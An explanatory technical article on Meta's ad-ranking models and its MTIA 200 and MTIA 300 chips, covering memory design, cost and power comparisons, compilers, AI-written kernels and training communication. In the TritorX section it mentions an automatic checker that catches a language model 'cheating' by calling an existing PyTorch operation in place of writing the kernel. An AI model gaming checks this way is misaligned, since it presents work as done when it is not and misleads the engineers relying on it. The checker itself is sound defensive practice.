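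Meta mainly uses GEM, the Generative Ads Recommendation Model, to train the smaller models that rank ads for users. Meta (2025) said in a November post that GEM learns from people's activity with both ads and ordinary posts across several products. For example, it can use activity on Instagram video ads to improve predictions for the Facebook feed.

One way to pass on this knowledge is distillation, in which a small model learns to match both the recorded outcomes and a large model's predictions. If a person did not click on an ad, GEM might estimate that the chance of a click was 4%, which gives the smaller model more information about how suitable the ad was than the recorded outcome alone. GEM's predictions can be out of date by the time the smaller model learns from them, so Meta adds a component that corrects them using recent results. The smaller models can also reuse some of GEM's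 parameters and its internal representations of people and ads.

Meta reported that GEM increased ad conversions, such as purchases, by 5% on Instagram and 3% in the Facebook feed in the second quarter of 2025. Meta doubled the number of GPUs used to train GEM in the fourth quarter. In August, Meta's *Training GEM at LLM Scale* (2026) still described GEM as running on several thousand latest-generation GPUs, with trillions of parameters in its embedding tables and billions elsewhere. PyTorch's *Generalized Dot-Product Attention* describes tests of attention code for GEM on Nvidia B200 GPUs in Meta's clusters.

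An MTIA chip can still rank ads using a smaller model that learned from GEM on GPUs. Meta has not listed the chips that run these smaller models.

Meta (2026) announced in March that one of its newest ad-ranking models, the Adaptive Ranking Model, runs on groups of GPUs. Instagram has used the model since the fourth quarter of 2025. It has about a trillion parameters, and its embedding tables are too large for the memory of any single GPU. In January, Li described a new model for ads in Instagram's feed, Stories and Reels. She was almost certainly referring to the same one, since the launch date and the 3% rise in conversions match.

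The Adaptive Ranking Model processes a person's history once per request, which makes it practical to use long histories. Traditional models repeat this work for every candidate ad. Meta also sends each request to a model of suitable complexity, so the largest model does not have to handle every request. The announcement mentions efficiency gains on several types of hardware but does not name MTIA.

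Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026) describes an ad system that does part of its sequence modelling before a person opens the app. A large model processes thousands of the person's past actions and stores a summary. When the person opens the app, a lighter model combines the summary with recent activity and the candidate ads. Meta can keep enlarging the first model without delaying anyone's feed, but that model cannot take account of the candidate ads because it finishes before they are known. Meta does not specify which chips run either model.

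### Posts, Reels and the missing share

Less is known about organic (unpaid) content. Meta said in March that MTIA chips run inference for it, but did not name a feed or model. Ding and colleagues tuned ULTRA-HSTU for Nvidia H100 and AMD MI300 GPUs. They do not mention an MTIA version or name the products that use ULTRA-HSTU. Meta's public material therefore does not establish how much of the ranking for Reels, for example, runs on MTIA.

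The number of MTIA chips cannot fill this gap, because Meta has not said how many GPUs do the same work. A list of the models that have an MTIA version would not be enough either, because Coburn and colleagues report that Meta can shift a model's live traffic between MTIA and GPUs. A single ad request can also pass through several families of models, so an MTIA chip might retrieve an ad that a GPU then ranks.

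Even if Meta published a percentage, its meaning would depend on what the company counted. In the funnel example above, chips that ran only retrieval would do about 89% of the arithmetic but none of the final selection.

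## How does MTIA 200 run recommendation models, and what does it save?

The MTIA 200 stores a recommendation model's most-used data in 256 megabytes of on-chip SRAM and the rest in cheap LPDDR, with no HBM. Coburn and colleagues report an average saving of 44%, which comes mostly from cheaper hardware rather than lower power use. On four of nine production models, the chip did less work per watt than the GPU. Engineers also have to adapt models to the chip, and one of Meta's most important ads models at first cost twice as much to run on it as on GPUs.

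### Keeping the busiest data in SRAM

The MTIA 200 does its arithmetic in 64 processing elements, arranged in an eight-by-eight grid. Each element has 384 kilobytes of very fast local memory, two small processor cores and several specialised units for jobs such as multiplying matrices, adding up partial results or moving data. The cores mainly issue commands, which the units carry out as soon as their data arrives, so one unit can fetch the next block of numbers while another multiplies the current one.

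All 64 processing elements share the SRAM, which is 13 times as fast as the LPDDR. The chip's speed therefore depends on how often the data it needs is in the SRAM.

Meta divides the SRAM into two parts, whose sizes it can adjust in steps of 32 megabytes. Software controls one part and normally uses it for activations, the intermediate results that one layer of a model passes to the next. The hardware manages the other part as a cache, which mostly holds the layers' parameters. Activations get the software-controlled part because the model can keep reusing the same space, overwriting results it no longer needs with new ones. Pushing activations out of the SRAM would also force the chip to write them to LPDDR, whereas it can discard parameters because the LPDDR already has a copy.

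With this arrangement, the dense layers read over 95% of their data from SRAM. Embedding lookups read 40% to 60% of their data from SRAM, which is high given that 100 gigabytes of embedding tables would be about 400 times the size of the SRAM. This is presumably because many requests look up the same popular items.

A rough calculation shows why 95% is enough. If both memories work at the same time, the LPDDR can supply about 7% of the data before it starts to hold the chip back:

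- At a 95% hit rate, the LPDDR supplies only 5%, so the chip can use the SRAM's full speed.
- At 90%, the LPDDR limits the total to about 2 terabytes a second, a quarter less than the SRAM could deliver alone.
- At 50%, the total is about 0.4 terabytes a second, only twice the speed of the LPDDR alone.

Embedding lookups are therefore slow on this chip, but Coburn and colleagues note that the lookups take up a smaller share of running time as models grow.

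The design is less efficient when a layer has too many parameters to stay in SRAM and the chip must read them from LPDDR. The paper describes one such layer with 109 megabytes of parameters and a batch size of 512. The chip performs 512 operations per byte of parameters, but it needs 864 per byte read from LPDDR to keep its arithmetic units busy, so it can reach at most 59% of its peak rate. A larger batch would raise that limit but might push activations out of SRAM. The engineers instead made the chip fetch parameters before it needed them and send them to many processing elements at once. This cut latency by 45% and used over 95% of the LPDDR's bandwidth, which leaves little room for improvement without faster memory.

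Performance suffers more when the activations themselves don't fit in SRAM. Engineers working on a large ads model tried a change that would have tripled the embedding data entering its final part. The activations overflowed into LPDDR, and throughput fell by 90%. That is close to the worst case, since a model limited only by memory speed would lose about 92% if all its traffic moved from SRAM to LPDDR.

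Meta rejected the change and instead added two more DHEN interaction layers. The layers improved predictions by a similar amount, and their activations were small enough to stay in SRAM. The chip thus led Meta to design the model with more computation rather than more input data.

### Results on nine production models

Coburn and colleagues compare the MTIA 200 with a GPU on nine production models, labeled LC (low complexity) or HC (high complexity). In the table, a performance figure of 1 means the two are equal. The savings were calculated from performance per total cost of ownership (TCO), the work done per unit of total cost.

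| Model | Million operations per item | Performance per TCO | Saving for the same work | Performance per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LC1 | 15 | 2.02 | 50% | 1.21 |
| LC2 | 50 | 1.52 | 34% | 0.91 |
| LC3 | 57 | 1.53 | 35% | 0.90 |
| LC4 | 91 | 1.68 | 40% | 1.01 |
| LC5 | 105 | 2.10 | 52% | 1.20 |
| HC1 | 480 | 1.80 | 44% | 1.06 |
| HC2 | 600 | 1.33 | 25% | 0.80 |
| HC3 | 940 | 1.70 | 41% | 1.02 |
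| HC4 | 1,000 | 1.38 | 28% | 0.83 |

The saving is 1 − 1/ratio. For example, on HC1, MTIA 200 does 1.8 times as much work per dollar as the GPU, so the same work costs 1/1.8, or about 56%, as much, a saving of 44% rather than 80%.

The nine savings average about 39%, less than the 44% that Meta reports for the models it had launched on the chip. A saving of 44% requires a ratio of about 1.79, which only LC1, LC5 and HC1 reach. Coburn and colleagues do not explain how they calculated their average. They may have included other models, or given more weight to those that use the most hardware.

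The results per watt are much less favourable. LC2, LC3, HC2 and HC4 do worse than on the GPU, and HC2 needs 25% more power for the same work. Across the nine models, performance per watt averages 0.99 times the GPU's, so the two are about equal overall.

Performance per TCO is between 1.66 and 1.75 times performance per watt for every model in the table. This suggests that Meta assumed a fixed cost and a fixed power for each kind of hardware, so only throughput varied between models. It also implies that an MTIA system costs about 40% less per watt than a GPU system. A model that only matched the GPU on performance per watt would still save Meta about 40%. Coburn and colleagues say that GPUs are harder to beat on power because their makers have spent much longer optimising it.

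A model's complexity explains only part of the variation. LC1 and LC2 are both simple, but LC1 runs in batches of about 4,000 items and LC2 in batches of 512, so LC1 gets more use from each parameter it loads. HC1 needs little memory for its size, which allows a batch of about 2,000. HC2 puts more load on the server's main processors. Meta also spent more time optimising HC1 than HC2 or HC4, because HC1 brings in much more revenue.

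Meta made all these measurements itself, and Coburn and colleagues do not name the GPU used for comparison. A newer or cheaper GPU could reduce or eliminate the saving. They do say that a server with 24 MTIA 200s has about the same total performance as one with eight of the GPUs, so roughly three MTIA chips replace one GPU.

Smaller chips can also reduce waste, because Meta has to reserve enough hardware for peak demand and can match that demand more closely with small chips. Suppose a model needs the capacity of 1.2 GPUs at its peak. Meta would have to reserve two GPUs, and 40% of their capacity would be idle even at peak. Four MTIA 200s could do the same work with only 10% idle. Coburn and colleagues report that the chip's efficiency relative to GPUs was 5% to 90% better in production than in offline tests with recorded traffic, and they attribute part of the difference to this effect.

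### Moving a major ads model from GPUs

The paper's most detailed case study covers one of Meta's top five models, the same one that lost 90% of its throughput in the rejected change.

In its first test on the MTIA 200, the model achieved only 50% of the GPU's performance per TCO. Meta had designed it for GPUs and had not yet optimised it for its own chip. Eight months later it reached 180%, with 2% more performance per watt. Meanwhile, other engineers kept changing the model to improve its predictions, which raised its complexity almost sevenfold, to 940 million operations per item. Its embedding tables took up tens of gigabytes, so Meta split the model across two chips.

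The engineers made several kinds of change:

1. **They combined operations.** Several layers used the same rearranged input, so the engineers merged them into one operation, which reduced the activations and made better use of the SRAM. They also grouped hundreds of small normalisation steps, which rescale a layer's values, so that the chip spent less time starting each one. In the attention blocks, a single custom kernel replaced a series of steps that cut up, reshaped and rejoined data.
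2. **They chose a suitable kernel for each layer.** The fastest way to multiply two grids of numbers depends on their shapes. Picking the best kernel for each shape halved the latency of the merge network, the part of the model that combines the embeddings and makes the prediction.
3. **They kept the activations small.** This is where they rejected the larger embedding input and added the two DHEN layers.
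4. **They postponed some copying.** When a batch contains many ads for one person, the model normally copies the person's data for every ad. After a change to the model, its early layers needed only the person's data, so the engineers moved the copying to a later point. Throughput rose by 17%.
5. **They reorganised the queue of jobs.** Each request needs embedding lookups and then a run of the merge network. Sometimes the chip started the next request's lookups before it had finished the current request, which made the current one wait. The engineers combined two types of lookup into one job, which halved the number of lookup jobs. The time within which 99% of requests finished fell from 99 to 86 milliseconds, and the chip could handle more traffic within the model's 100-millisecond limit.

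Coburn and colleagues do not report how much each of these changes contributed to the final 180%. Some, such as postponing the copying, could in principle help a GPU too, so the comparison depends partly on whether the GPU version received the same improvements. Meta says that it starts from the same trained model and optimises it for each kind of hardware.

The model is evidently HC3 in the table, since its complexity and performance per watt match. But HC3 has a performance per TCO of 1.70 there, not 1.80, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy. The saving would be 41% with the lower figure and 44% with the higher one.

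Eight months of work makes sense for a model that generates so much advertising revenue, but it would be impractical for every model. Meta's ad-ranking system often has more than 1,500 models, according to Meta's KernelEvolve paper.

### Translating and tuning the other models

Engineers at Meta write their models in PyTorch as a series of operations, and the chip needs a kernel for each one. Many of these kernels are now written in Triton, a Python-like language originally made for GPUs. Engineers can write them by hand, or PyTorch's TorchInductor can generate them, often merging several neighbouring operations into one kernel. A compiler then converts the kernels into instructions for the chip.

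Meta had to write a new compiler for this, because the MTIA 200 works so differently from a GPU. Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Triton for MTIA*, describe three main differences:

- A GPU runs many threads at once, each working on its own piece of data. A kernel on the MTIA 200 sends commands to specialised units, which process whole blocks.
- A GPU's caches automatically keep recently used data close to the processor. On the MTIA 200, the kernel must itself move data into and out of each processing element's memory.
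- When one group of threads on a GPU has to wait for data, the hardware switches to another. A kernel on the MTIA 200 must issue its commands early enough to keep every unit busy.

The compiler handles most of this for the programmer. In tests on the chip, Triton kernels for matrix multiplication ran at over 80% of the theoretical maximum speed, about as fast as kernels that experts wrote in C++, a lower-level language. Triton kernels for 17 less common operations also generally matched the experts' versions.

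By the second quarter of 2025, Meta was using Triton kernels in about 60 types of model on the MTIA 200, three times as many as a quarter earlier. These kernels accounted for half of the models' layers and 47% of the running time outside matrix multiplication.

Moving existing GPU kernels was harder. Of the 16 that engineers moved to MTIA, 11 worked without changes and were fast enough to use. Some GPU kernels relied on behaviour that Triton does not define, such as the value a program receives when it skips a memory read.

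Meta said in March 2026 that models need no "MTIA-specific rewrites". This refers to getting a model to run, and it may well be true for models built from standard PyTorch operations, but models with custom GPU kernels can need extra work. The ads model in the case study ran from the start but needed months of changes before it was worth using.

Meta has automated much of the tuning. Its software tries different batch sizes on recorded traffic and tests how long to wait to combine requests into a batch. It also determines how to divide the SRAM and how many chips a model needs. To choose kernels, it at first tested every available kernel on every layer of a certain type, which took too long. It now looks up similar layers in a database of earlier results, which is up to 1,000 times faster and finds kernels that perform within 5% of the best. Coburn and colleagues report that automatically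 tuned models are at least as efficient as earlier models that engineers tuned by hand.

Before moving a model to MTIA, Meta compares the chip with the model's current hardware in live A/B tests. It runs the same trained model on both, in the same data-centre regions, and splits users' requests between them. It then compares prediction accuracy, speed, error rates and business results such as ad revenue. Revenue matters because a chip that made ad predictions slightly worse could easily lose more money than it saved. Coburn and colleagues report that the MTIA 200 met its latency targets and that its predictions were of comparable quality.

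### Kernels written by AI

A model can be hard to deploy on MTIA if even one of its operations has no kernel. Meta's ad-ranking models use over 200 operations just to prepare their input data, for example to shorten lists or sort values into ranges. If the accelerator cannot perform one of them, Meta may have to prepare the data on separate CPU servers or postpone the launch until someone writes the kernel.

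Preparing data on a separate group of CPU servers adds delay. For one production model on MTIA, 99% of requests finished within 61 milliseconds when the machine making the request prepared the data itself, and within 97 milliseconds when the separate servers did, which is close to ad ranking's 100-millisecond limit.

Meta has developed two AI systems to write the missing kernels. TritorX is designed to cover as many operations as possible, and KernelEvolve also optimizes the kernels for speed.

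*Agentic Operator Generation for ML ASICs* (Hammond, Markosyan and colleagues, 2025) describes how TritorX uses a language model to write kernels. TritorX gives the model PyTorch's documentation for an operation and three finished kernels as examples. An automatic checker looks for invalid code and for cheating, such as calling an existing PyTorch operation instead of implementing it. TritorX then runs the kernel on an MTIA chip and compares the results with those from a CPU. If there is an error, it sends the details back to the model, which can try up to 15 times before TritorX starts again.

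TritorX produced working kernels for 481 of 568 PyTorch operations, or 84.7%. Each kernel passed every test for its operation, with over 20,000 tests in total. A run on 200 MTIA chips was 95% complete after two hours, and the remaining operations could take another six to eight hours.

The 84.7% figure combines the successes of many runs. A single run using GPT-OSS 120B, an openly available model from OpenAI, covered 72% of the operations, and one using Meta's Code World Model covered 55%. Hammond and colleagues also excluded some operations in advance, including those that use complex numbers, which MTIA does not support, or random numbers, which are hard to check.

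In tests on two of Meta's internal recommendation models, TritorX covered about 80% of the operations. This saves a lot of work, but a model needs all its operations, so engineers would still have to provide the other 20%. TritorX also doesn't optimise for speed, so a kernel that passes its tests may still be too slow for production.

KernelEvolve writes kernels by searching through possible versions. A language model writes several versions, and the system tests each one for correctness and speed and measures what is slowing it down. It then develops new versions from the most promising ones, sometimes over hundreds of steps. Public language models have not learned to program MTIA, because Meta keeps the details private, so KernelEvolve gives them the relevant documentation. According to Meta, KernelEvolve reduces weeks of expert work to hours.

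One operation that KernelEvolve optimised for the MTIA 200 replaces large ID numbers with consecutive ones. For example, if the known IDs are 100, 200 and 300, then 300 becomes 3, and an unknown ID such as 999 becomes 0. KernelEvolve merged four PyTorch operations into a single kernel, which cut the time for a batch of 50,000 from 8.1 to 2.0 milliseconds. With a batch of 2,000, the new kernel ran at 0.78 times the speed of the original, so Meta uses the original in such cases.

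A second new kernel, which sorts quantities such as age into ranges, ran 2.9 to 9.3 times as fast as the PyTorch version on the MTIA 200.

These comparisons favor KernelEvolve because the MTIA 200 lacked some operations that the original versions needed, so PyTorch had to run those operations on the server's CPU and move data back and forth. On a newer chip with fewer missing operations, which Meta calls MTIA v3 (probably the MTIA 300), the ID kernel was at most 1.36 times as fast as the original, and the kernel for ranges was 2.3 to 3.1 times as fast. Much of the improvement on the MTIA 200 therefore probably came from filling gaps in its software.

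Two of KernelEvolve's other results do not apply to the MTIA 200. It wrote correct kernels for 160 PyTorch operations on each of three kinds of hardware, but the MTIA chip in that test was the newer one. It also raised an ads model's training throughput on MTIA by over 25%, but Meta does not use the MTIA 200 for training.

### The price of cheaper memory, and other limits

The LPDDR memory in the MTIA 200 has no built-in error correction, the extra data and checks that let a computer repair a flipped bit. The chip's memory controller can correct errors instead, but less efficiently. When Meta designed the chip, it did not know how often errors would occur, so it left open whether to use the controller's error correction.

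Of the first 1,700 servers Meta examined, 24% had memory errors, usually on one card. Engineers then deliberately introduced errors to measure the harm. A single wrong bit in an embedding lookup, or in certain positions of a parameter, could ruin the output. The engineers considered protecting only the most sensitive data, but could not find a good compromise between speed and safety. Meta's product teams could detect problems such as a sudden fall in ad revenue, but so many errors would have overwhelmed them.

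Meta therefore switched on error correction everywhere, which costs 10% to 15% of the chip's throughput. The published results already include this loss.

Meta recovered some of the speed by running the chip faster than planned. It tested about 3,000 chips and found that it could raise their frequency from 1.1 to 1.35 gigahertz with almost no increase in failures. Throughput rose by 5% to 20%, depending on the model.

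Most of Meta's recommendation models use 16-bit numbers because switching to 8-bit often speeds up a whole model by only a few percent. The MTIA 200 can in theory perform 354 trillion 8-bit operations a second, twice its 16-bit rate. But converting numbers to and from the 8-bit format takes time, so even large layers run only about 1.6 times as fast. Only a few layers are large enough to benefit, and some are too sensitive to the loss of precision.

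The chip can also double its arithmetic rate by skipping parameters that are zero, if at least two in every group of four are zero. Meta rarely uses this feature either, because forcing so many parameters to zero makes the predictions less accurate. The relevant peak is therefore usually 177 trillion operations a second, not the 708 trillion possible with both features.

Very complex models remain difficult. Coburn and colleagues give contradictory limits, so it is unclear whether the chip can run a model that needs 2 billion operations per item. In one passage they are pessimistic, adding that requests would take too long even in small batches. In another they are optimistic, but they rely on further optimisation.

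Scoring 512 items at 2 billion operations each would take about 6 milliseconds at the chip's peak rate, so the arithmetic alone would not be the obstacle. The outcome depends on how much of the model's data fits in SRAM, so both statements could be true of different models. The slow LPDDR memory is also the main reason the chip is unsuitable for large language models.

Meta also has to find and fix the chip's faults itself. In 2024, a stress test revealed a design flaw that could make a server lose its connection to an MTIA 200 under heavy load. The flaw affected about 1% of the servers in the test and about 0.1% of production servers running certain models. The chip's control processor was waiting for data from the server's memory, but the reply was stuck behind traffic that was waiting for the control processor. Meta fixed the problem with a firmware update that moved the data into the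 chip's own SRAM. It released 23 firmware updates for the MTIA 200 across its data centres that year, compared with one or two a year for the GPUs it buys.

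## Why does training recommendation models need its own chip?

The large ads model that Meta moved from GPUs to the MTIA 200 runs on two chips, but training a recommendation model can take hundreds, which must exchange data several times in every step. Meta designed the MTIA 300 to speed up these exchanges. Its network interfaces are inside the chip's package, and separate hardware manages them while the processing elements continue calculating. On one production model, communication was 3.9 times faster than on a GPU cluster, but that figure excludes the rest of the training.

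### Spreading one model over many chips

A large recommendation model doesn't fit on one chip. A model with 150 billion parameters takes up 300 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, but the MTIA 300 has 216 gigabytes of memory. Training needs more space still, because the optimiser, which adjusts the parameters, usually stores additional values for each one.

Most of this data is in the embedding tables, so Meta divides the tables among the chips. The dense layers are much smaller, so each chip can hold a full copy and apply it to different examples. Engineers call this combination hybrid parallelism.

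The chips communicate through collective operations, exchanges in which a whole group takes part. Recommendation training mainly uses three:

- **AllToAll:** every chip sends a different piece of data to every other chip.
- **AllReduce:** every chip starts with a list of numbers and ends with the sum of all the lists. If one chip has (1, 4) and another has (3, 2), both end with (4, 6).
- **AllGather:** every chip starts with one piece of data and ends with a copy of all the pieces.

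A related operation, ReduceScatter, adds up the lists but leaves each chip with only one section of the total. Meta needed these operations before it had its own training chip. *Software-Hardware Co-design for Fast and Scalable Training of Deep Learning Recommendation Models* (Mudigere, Hao and colleagues, 2021) explains why Meta's GPU-based training used AllToAll and ReduceScatter as well as AllReduce.

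### One training step

A typical step with hybrid parallelism works like this:

1. Each chip takes its own batch of examples, such as records of ads that people clicked or ignored. It sends the IDs in those records to the chips that hold the relevant embedding tables.
2. Those chips look up the rows, add them together where necessary, and return the results in an AllToAll.
3. Each chip runs the dense layers on its own examples and compares the predictions with what people actually did. It then works backwards through the model to calculate gradients, which show how a small change in each parameter would affect the error.
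4. Another AllToAll returns the embedding gradients to the chips that hold the tables, and those chips update the rows.
5. An AllReduce adds up all the chips' gradients for the dense layers, so that every copy of those layers changes in the same way.
6. The optimiser updates the dense layers. If each chip updates only some of the parameters, an AllGather then gives every chip the full set.

A chip has to wait for embeddings to arrive before it can combine them, but other exchanges can overlap with calculation. For example, the gradients for the model's last layers are ready first, so the chips can start adding them up while they calculate the gradients for earlier layers.

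Communication can take longer than arithmetic. For a rough estimate, suppose each example uses 500 embeddings of 128 two-byte numbers. The embeddings take up 128 kilobytes, and the gradients sent back take up the same amount. If all of this data travels between racks at 200 gigabytes a second, the two transfers take about 1.3 microseconds per example.

If scoring an item takes 100 million operations, training on it takes about 300 million, because the backward calculation needs roughly twice as much arithmetic as the prediction. The MTIA 300 can perform about 600 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the arithmetic takes at least 0.5 microseconds. In this example, exchanging the embeddings would take more than twice as long as the arithmetic.

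A model with ten times as much arithmetic and the same embeddings would need 5 microseconds for its calculations, so communication would no longer be the main limit. In *HCCL*, a paper on the MTIA 300's communication software, Bland, Antunes and colleagues (2026) say that communication has taken up an increasing fraction of training time as Meta's models have become more complex.

They also recorded the exchanges in two real training jobs, one on 40 chips and the other on 256. Both jobs mostly used medium-sized and large collectives. The most time-consuming collective in recommendation models is AllToAllv, a version of AllToAll in which the pieces can have different sizes. These models need this flexibility because, for instance, some people have longer histories than others.

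### What is inside the MTIA 300

The MTIA 300's compute chiplet has 72 processing elements in a 12-by-6 grid, compared with 64 in the MTIA 200. The chip also uses newer TSMC manufacturing processes, with the compute chiplet made on a 3-nanometre process and the input/output chiplet on a 5-nanometre one, according to ServeTheHome's *Meta’s MTIA Custom AI Silicon at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Its peak rate is 1.2 quadrillion operations a second in MX8, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts internally developed AI chips for inference workloads* (2026). MX8 is a number format of about 8 bits in which a block of values shares one scale factor.

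Bland and colleagues write that Meta prioritized memory and networking over arithmetic. The 216 gigabytes of HBM store the model and also help reduce communication. Meta says the large memory lets each chip process a bigger batch, so a training job needs fewer chips.

A bigger batch also spreads the AllReduce time over more examples. A model that needs 100 million operations per item has roughly 50 million parameters in its dense layers, and their gradients take up 100 megabytes in a 16-bit format. With a common AllReduce method, each chip sends almost twice that, which takes about 0.25 milliseconds at 800 gigabytes a second. That works out to 0.25 microseconds per example with 1,000 examples per chip, and half that with 2,000. A bigger batch doesn't reduce the AllToAll time per example in the same way, because every additional example needs its own embeddings.

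Each of the two network chiplets has six interfaces that run at 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) a second. The interfaces support remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one machine read or write another's memory without involving the other machine's main processor.

In a typical GPU server, the network interface is on a separate card, and data reaches it through PCIe, the standard connection between a computer's components. The MTIA 300's data can reach the network without crossing PCIe. Krishnamurthy and Bland generalize too broadly when they add that in traditional GPU designs "the CPU must mediate between the accelerator and the network". Bland and colleagues themselves describe how Nvidia's communication library, NCCL, lets programs on the GPU send work directly to a network interface.

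The chip also starts each transfer faster. Normally, a processor writes a request to memory and then notifies the network interface, which has to fetch the request. On the MTIA 300, the processor writes the request directly into the interface, and this write also serves as the notification. Krishnamurthy and Bland say this saves about 800 nanoseconds per operation. The drawback is that the interface has limited room for requests and connections, but Bland and colleagues report that Meta's workloads stay well below the limit.

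**The message engines.** Sixteen message engines carry out the collectives. Each has three parts:

- a small processor core, which reads the instructions for a collective and decides when each operation can start
- a unit that passes requests to the correct network interface
- a near-memory compute unit, which copies data and adds numbers together

The near-memory units let the chip run an AllReduce without using its processing elements. When gradients arrive from another chip, these units add them to the local gradients. Together, the 16 units can process 2.8 terabytes a second, more than twice the speed of the network, so the additions do not slow the transfers. The units add in 32-bit precision even when the data is in a 16-bit format, which reduces rounding errors.

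### How a GPU does the same work

An Nvidia GPU does its calculations in units called streaming multiprocessors. NCCL runs each collective as a program on some of these units. It uses only a small number of them to leave more for training, but those it uses are unavailable for training calculations while the collective runs.

Meta says that GPUs can lose over 20% of their compute throughput when calculation and communication overlap, compared with less than 0.5% for the MTIA 300. Suppose a training step has 10 milliseconds of calculation, and communication runs alongside it for 6 milliseconds. A GPU that loses 20% of its throughput during those 6 milliseconds completes only 4.8 milliseconds of the calculation, so the whole calculation takes 11.2 milliseconds. On the MTIA 300, it would take about 10.03 milliseconds.

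This would make the calculation take about 12% longer on the GPU, a useful but limited difference. Meta's wording also suggests that 20% is a possible loss rather than an average, and Meta does not name the GPU in its post.

Nvidia also has ways to move collectives off the GPU. Its SHARP technology lets network switches add up the numbers as they pass through, and its BlueField processors can run communication software next to the network interface. Both work outside the GPU, whereas the MTIA 300's message engines are inside the chip's package and can use its memory directly.

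### Compiling a collective in advance

The message engines get their instructions from the Hoot Collective Communication Library (HCCL), which Meta engineers developed together with the chip. When a PyTorch program requests a collective, HCCL works out all the necessary operations before the collective starts. The host, the server's main processor, then copies this plan into the chip's memory and takes no further part in the collective.

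A plan consists of lists of operations that the message engines can run in parallel. An operation can transfer data, add or copy numbers, or wait for a signal. The plan also specifies which operations depend on others. For example, a message engine may have to receive gradients before adding them, and finish adding them before sending the result.

Bland and colleagues illustrate one plan, an AllReduce with four chips in a ring. Usually, each chip divides its list of gradients into four sections and sends one to the next chip, which adds its own gradients for that section and passes the result on. After three rounds, each chip has the complete sum of a different section. The chips then pass these sums around the ring for three more rounds, until every chip has all four.

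Each chip therefore sends six quarter-lists, or 1.5 times its original data. With more chips, the amount each one sends approaches twice its original data but never reaches it. HCCL can divide the data among several rings so that more of the message engines work at once.

Compiling takes time, but the host can prepare one collective while the chip does other work. Bland and colleagues found that this preparation did not delay their training workloads. HCCL can also reuse a saved plan, which takes the host less than 10 microseconds.

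If data arrives before the receiving chip has set aside space for it, the chip rejects it and the sender has to wait before trying again, with a longer wait after each failure. To avoid this, HCCL can make the sender wait for a signal that the receiver is ready. In some collectives, only the first transfer needs this signal, because the plan guarantees space for the rest.

### When data has to leave the rack

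A fast local network joins the sixteen MTIA 300s in a rack into a scale-up domain, and a slower scale-out network connects the racks. Bland and colleagues describe a configuration in which each chip has eight interfaces to the local network, which provide 800 gigabytes a second, and two to the scale-out network, which provide 200 gigabytes a second.

Take an AllToAll over 32 chips in two full racks, in which each chip has 32 gigabytes of data, one gigabyte for each chip including itself:

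- 16 gigabytes go to the other rack. At 200 gigabytes a second, this takes 80 milliseconds.
- 15 gigabytes go to the other chips in the same rack. At 800 gigabytes a second, this takes about 19 milliseconds.
- 1 gigabyte stays where it is.

The local and long-distance transfers can happen at the same time, so the whole exchange takes 80 milliseconds. That is an effective bandwidth of 32 ÷ 0.08 = 400 gigabytes a second, half the speed of the local network. The local network is idle for about three-quarters of the time.

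The effective bandwidth falls further as the job grows, because more of the data has to leave the rack. The next table divides 200 gigabytes a second by the share of the data that leaves.

| Chips | Racks | Share of data leaving the rack | Maximum effective bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2 | 50% | 400 GB/s |
| 64 | 4 | 75% | 267 GB/s |
| 128 | 8 | 87.5% | 229 GB/s |
| 256 | 16 | 93.75% | 213 GB/s |

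These are theoretical limits, but in tests with up to 128 chips, Bland and colleagues also saw bandwidth move closer to the speed of the network between racks as more data had to leave each rack.

An AllGather can avoid much of this slowdown because every chip needs the same data. A piece can travel to another rack once, and the chips there can then share it over their local network. In an AllToAll, each piece is meant for a different chip, so local sharing cannot reduce the amount of data sent between racks.

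For example, suppose 128 chips in eight racks each have one gigabyte to share. If every chip collected each piece separately, it would spend 560 milliseconds fetching 112 gigabytes from other racks. Instead, it can collect one gigabyte from a matching chip in each of the seven other racks, which takes 35 milliseconds. The 16 chips in each rack then exchange the eight gigabytes each now holds. Each chip receives 120 gigabytes from its neighbours, which takes 150 milliseconds.

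If the two stages overlap well, the AllGather takes about 150 milliseconds, for an effective bandwidth of about 847 gigabytes a second. Bland and colleagues measured 838 gigabytes a second with 128 chips. They attribute this result to algorithms that account for the two networks' different speeds, so their method is probably similar to the one in this example.

### Is the network speed 1 or 1.2 terabytes a second?

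The MTIA 300 has 12 interfaces, which can carry 1.2 terabytes a second in total. Bland and colleagues say that Meta initially used ten of them, for 1 terabyte a second, and kept two in reserve. Whether Meta uses the other two depends on the models' needs and on the extra power and cost.

If Meta connected those two to the network between racks, that network's speed would double to 400 gigabytes a second per chip. The AllToAll over 32 chips would then take 40 milliseconds instead of 80, if the switches between the racks could carry the additional traffic. Meta could also move interfaces from one network to the other by changing the wiring, without a new chip.

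It is less clear how the 12 interfaces are divided between the network inside a rack and the one between racks. Krishnamurthy and Bland give speeds of up to 1 terabyte a second inside a rack and 200 gigabytes a second between racks, which together would use all 12. Bland and colleagues give 800 gigabytes a second inside a rack, which would use eight, but they also report measuring 940 gigabytes a second there, more than eight interfaces could deliver.

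The tested racks may have had ten interfaces per chip on the local network. The same paper puts the MTIA 300's local bandwidth at 2.2 times that of Nvidia's H100 GPU, which supports this. An H100 can send 450 gigabytes a second over its local network, so the MTIA 300's figure would be about 1 terabyte a second. But the paper does not explain the discrepancy, so 800 gigabytes a second is the safer figure for the configuration it describes.

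### What Meta has measured

The 940 gigabytes a second is the highest speed for a collective within one rack. Bland and colleagues tested AllToAllv, AllGather and AllReduce with different amounts of data, using 1,000 measured runs after 100 warm-up runs. They excluded the time to copy instructions to the chip and schedule the work, because in a real model this usually happens during earlier calculations. The result therefore measures how well the chip uses its network once a collective has started.

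Bland and colleagues measured interference by running a large matrix multiplication on 16 chips while the message engines carried out 100 collectives in a row. The multiplication slowed by at most about 1 trillion operations a second, or around 0.5%. They think it slowed because the network interfaces were using the HBM at the same time.

Matrix multiplication is a favourable test because it depends less on memory bandwidth than embedding lookups do. The MTIA 300's HBM can supply about 6 terabytes a second, and the network could use up to a third of that when it moves 1 terabyte a second in each direction. Lookups might therefore slow down by more than 0.5% during a large exchange, even though the message engines leave the processing elements free.

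The 3.9-fold improvement comes from a production recommendation model with 150 billion parameters, running on 40 MTIA 300s. Meta compared its total communication time with that of an "equivalent GPU cluster", but did not name the GPU or say whether "equivalent" meant the same number of chips, the same cost or something else.

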